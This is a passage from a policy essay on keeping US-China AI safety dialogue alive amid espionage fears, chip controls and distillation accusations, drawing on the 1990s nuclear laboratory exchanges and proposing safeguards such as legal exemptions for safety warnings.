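There is less evidence that American politicians punish contact with China on AI safety as such. Critics attacked Sanders's panel, but seventeen senators later publicly asked Trump to negotiate with Xi. They probably would not have done so if any contact were politically fatal.

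Researchers have more to fear than senators do because they need visas, grants and permission to travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal secrets. Xiao writes that opportunities for direct contact are increasingly limited, and that experts should be able to join technical discussions without worrying that doing so will make future travel harder. So a Chinese scientist may stay away from a safety meeting even if no American rule forbids attending.

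Leaders can reduce this fear. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that Trump and Xi did not need a formal agreement. She said they could "create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. The two presidents later endorsed an official dialogue, so a researcher who attends a related meeting can now point to that policy. This may not help someone who works for one of the accused companies.

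### The nuclear laboratory exchanges

Security fears have ended American safety work with China before. In the mid-1990s the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, began working with their Chinese counterpart, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, on ways to verify arms control agreements and protect nuclear material from theft. In July 1998 they demonstrated a joint system at an institute near Beijing, with sensors, cameras, seals and computerised records that would show if anyone had removed material. The equipment did not make Chinese bombs more powerful, and a thief who stole Chinese plutonium could have threatened Americans too.

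The exchanges ended in the uproar around the Cox Report. A House committee under Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads, and published a declassified version of its findings in May 1999. Congress then restricted visits to the laboratories by people from sensitive countries. China had also suspended arms control talks that May, after American planes bombed its embassy in Belgrade, so the exchanges might have stopped for a while even without the spy scandal.

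The fear of espionage had some basis. American intelligence agencies agreed in April 1999 that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and that this had probably sped up its work on new warheads. But they couldn't determine how much of China's progress came from spying and how much from published sources, foreign contacts or its own scientists. Secrets could also leak through scientific contact. The physicist Peter Lee had pleaded guilty in 1997 to revealing secrets to Chinese scientists during a visit in 1985.

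There is much less evidence against the exchanges themselves. Most of the thefts that the Cox Report described took place before the programme began, and no public case links a stolen warhead design to it. The best-known suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, spent nine months in jail before prosecutors dropped 58 of their 59 charges in 2000. He pleaded guilty to the remaining charge, mishandling classified data, and the judge apologised to him for how the government had treated him.

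The two countries resumed cooperation on civilian nuclear security in the mid-2000s and later built the training centre near Beijing, but their weapons laboratories did not regain comparable contact. The United States therefore lost access to the Chinese specialists who handled the most dangerous material, and both countries lost the chance to extend the 1998 system to the sites that most needed it.

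AI safety presents the same difficulty, because the Chinese organisations whose precautions matter most to Americans, such as the makers of the strongest open-weight models, are also those that Washington most suspects. Excluding them would be easy to defend after a spy scandal, but it would leave American specialists discussing safety with people who don't build frontier models. The nuclear case is a reason to investigate whether an exchange leaked anything before closing it. It is also a reason to set strict limits on what visitors see, since one real leak could end the whole programme.

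### Did rivalry bring the two sides together?

Paul Triolo warned in May 2026 that publicly blaming China's progress on "illicit extraction" would make technical safety talks harder, according to Domino Theory. Four months later, three American agencies made that accusation publicly, and the dialogue still began within two weeks.

A second test came in November, when the rule on remote access to American chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The meeting is only modest evidence that chip controls don't stop talks, because China was hosting a summit of Pacific leaders that both presidents had long planned to attend, and cancelling their meeting would have embarrassed the host.

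The longer record also contradicts a simple version of the claim that decoupling crowds out safety dialogue. In 2025 the Trump administration eased some commercial restrictions, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell weaker AI chips to China, but held no AI safety dialogue. The dialogue began in 2026, while accusations were multiplying. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) explains the earlier lack of dialogue differently. The administration saw AI as a race to win and attacked international efforts to govern it, including those of allies, while accepting more commercial dealings with Chinese technology companies. On this account, decoupling from China had little to do with Washington's loss of interest in safety governance in general.

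Fear of powerful models probably brought the subject back. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on April 7, and on April 24 a Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda for the Beijing summit. Geopolitechs explains why such a model gave Washington reasons to involve China. If only American companies had to pass a review before release, Chinese companies would catch up faster. If only one country restricted access to its most dangerous models, terrorists could get equivalent ones from the other.

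Both reasons are stronger because China is close behind the frontier, and to that extent rivalry creates a reason for talks. Washington would have little need to discuss models capable of hacking with a country ten years from building one.

The same fear also led the US government to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's models in June. A powerful new model can therefore lead to tighter controls and more dialogue at the same time. An increase in dialogue alongside tighter controls doesn't show that the controls did no harm, because talks might have gone further without them.

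Decoupling could also leave the talks in place but strip them of technical content, so that leaders meet and officials announce a dialogue while specialists never compare their tests. The public record is consistent with this, since neither government has reported a technical session. It is also consistent with a slow start, or with the shortage of officials who know how to test models. A published list of participants and subjects from the next round would help distinguish these explanations.

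### Ways to protect the dialogue

Each way of insulating safety talks deals with a different threat.

| Method | What it protects against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agendas | Demands for chips or tariff cuts in return for safety work | The same senior officials may still run both sets of talks |
| Fixed meeting dates | A dialogue that lapses without anyone deciding to end it | Either government can cancel |
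| Legal exemptions for safety research | Lawyers who forbid more than the law does | They can't remove political suspicion |
| Meetings in third countries | Visa trouble and fear of travel | Participants may still face questions at home |

Keeping chip controls off the agenda helps, but the current AI talks are only partly separate from the trade talks. Bessent and He lead both, and Xiao notes that Bessent also floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies. Their seniority is useful when a decision needs top-level approval, but if the trade talks collapse, the AI talks may lose their leaders. A technical group with its own heads could keep meeting while the senior officials quarrelled.

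Fixed dates work best when both sides value the meetings. American and Soviet naval officers met nearly every year to review their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The United States and China have had similar regular talks on safety at sea since 1998, but China cancelled them after Pelosi's visit and did not return until April 2024. A schedule makes it obvious when one side stays away, but it doesn't prevent that. The AI exchange was due in November 2026, and nobody outside the two governments knows whether it happened on time.

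A closer precedent for legal exemptions comes from technical standards. After the United States added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, some American engineers stayed silent at international standards meetings or stayed away, because they feared that explaining a proposal to Huawei's staff would break the rules. Huawei kept attending, so the restriction reduced American influence. In June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed companies to share certain technology with Huawei for standards work, and in 2022 it extended this permission to other listed organisations.

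A similar exemption for AI safety could cover incident warnings, reporting formats and general descriptions of tests, while leaving out model weights, unpublished training methods and detailed tests for weapons. Most published research already needs no licence, so the exemption would help more with unpublished warnings and advice to companies on the US Entity List, such as Z.ai. Funding agencies would also have to accept it, since a researcher can obey export law and still lose a grant. Yaqi Li, in China Focus, goes further and asks Congress to ensure that research money doesn't depend on avoiding Chinese partners altogether. That would also protect work with military laboratories, which a narrower exemption could exclude.

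Officials should write the exemption for safety warnings before they impose further penalties over distillation. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, recommends that the government respond to distillation with legal measures that escalate in phases. If the Treasury froze Moonshot's assets and barred Americans from dealing with it, an American engineer who found a dangerous flaw in its Kimi model might need a lawyer's approval before helping the company fix it. With a standing permission for safety warnings, the engineer could call the company the same day.
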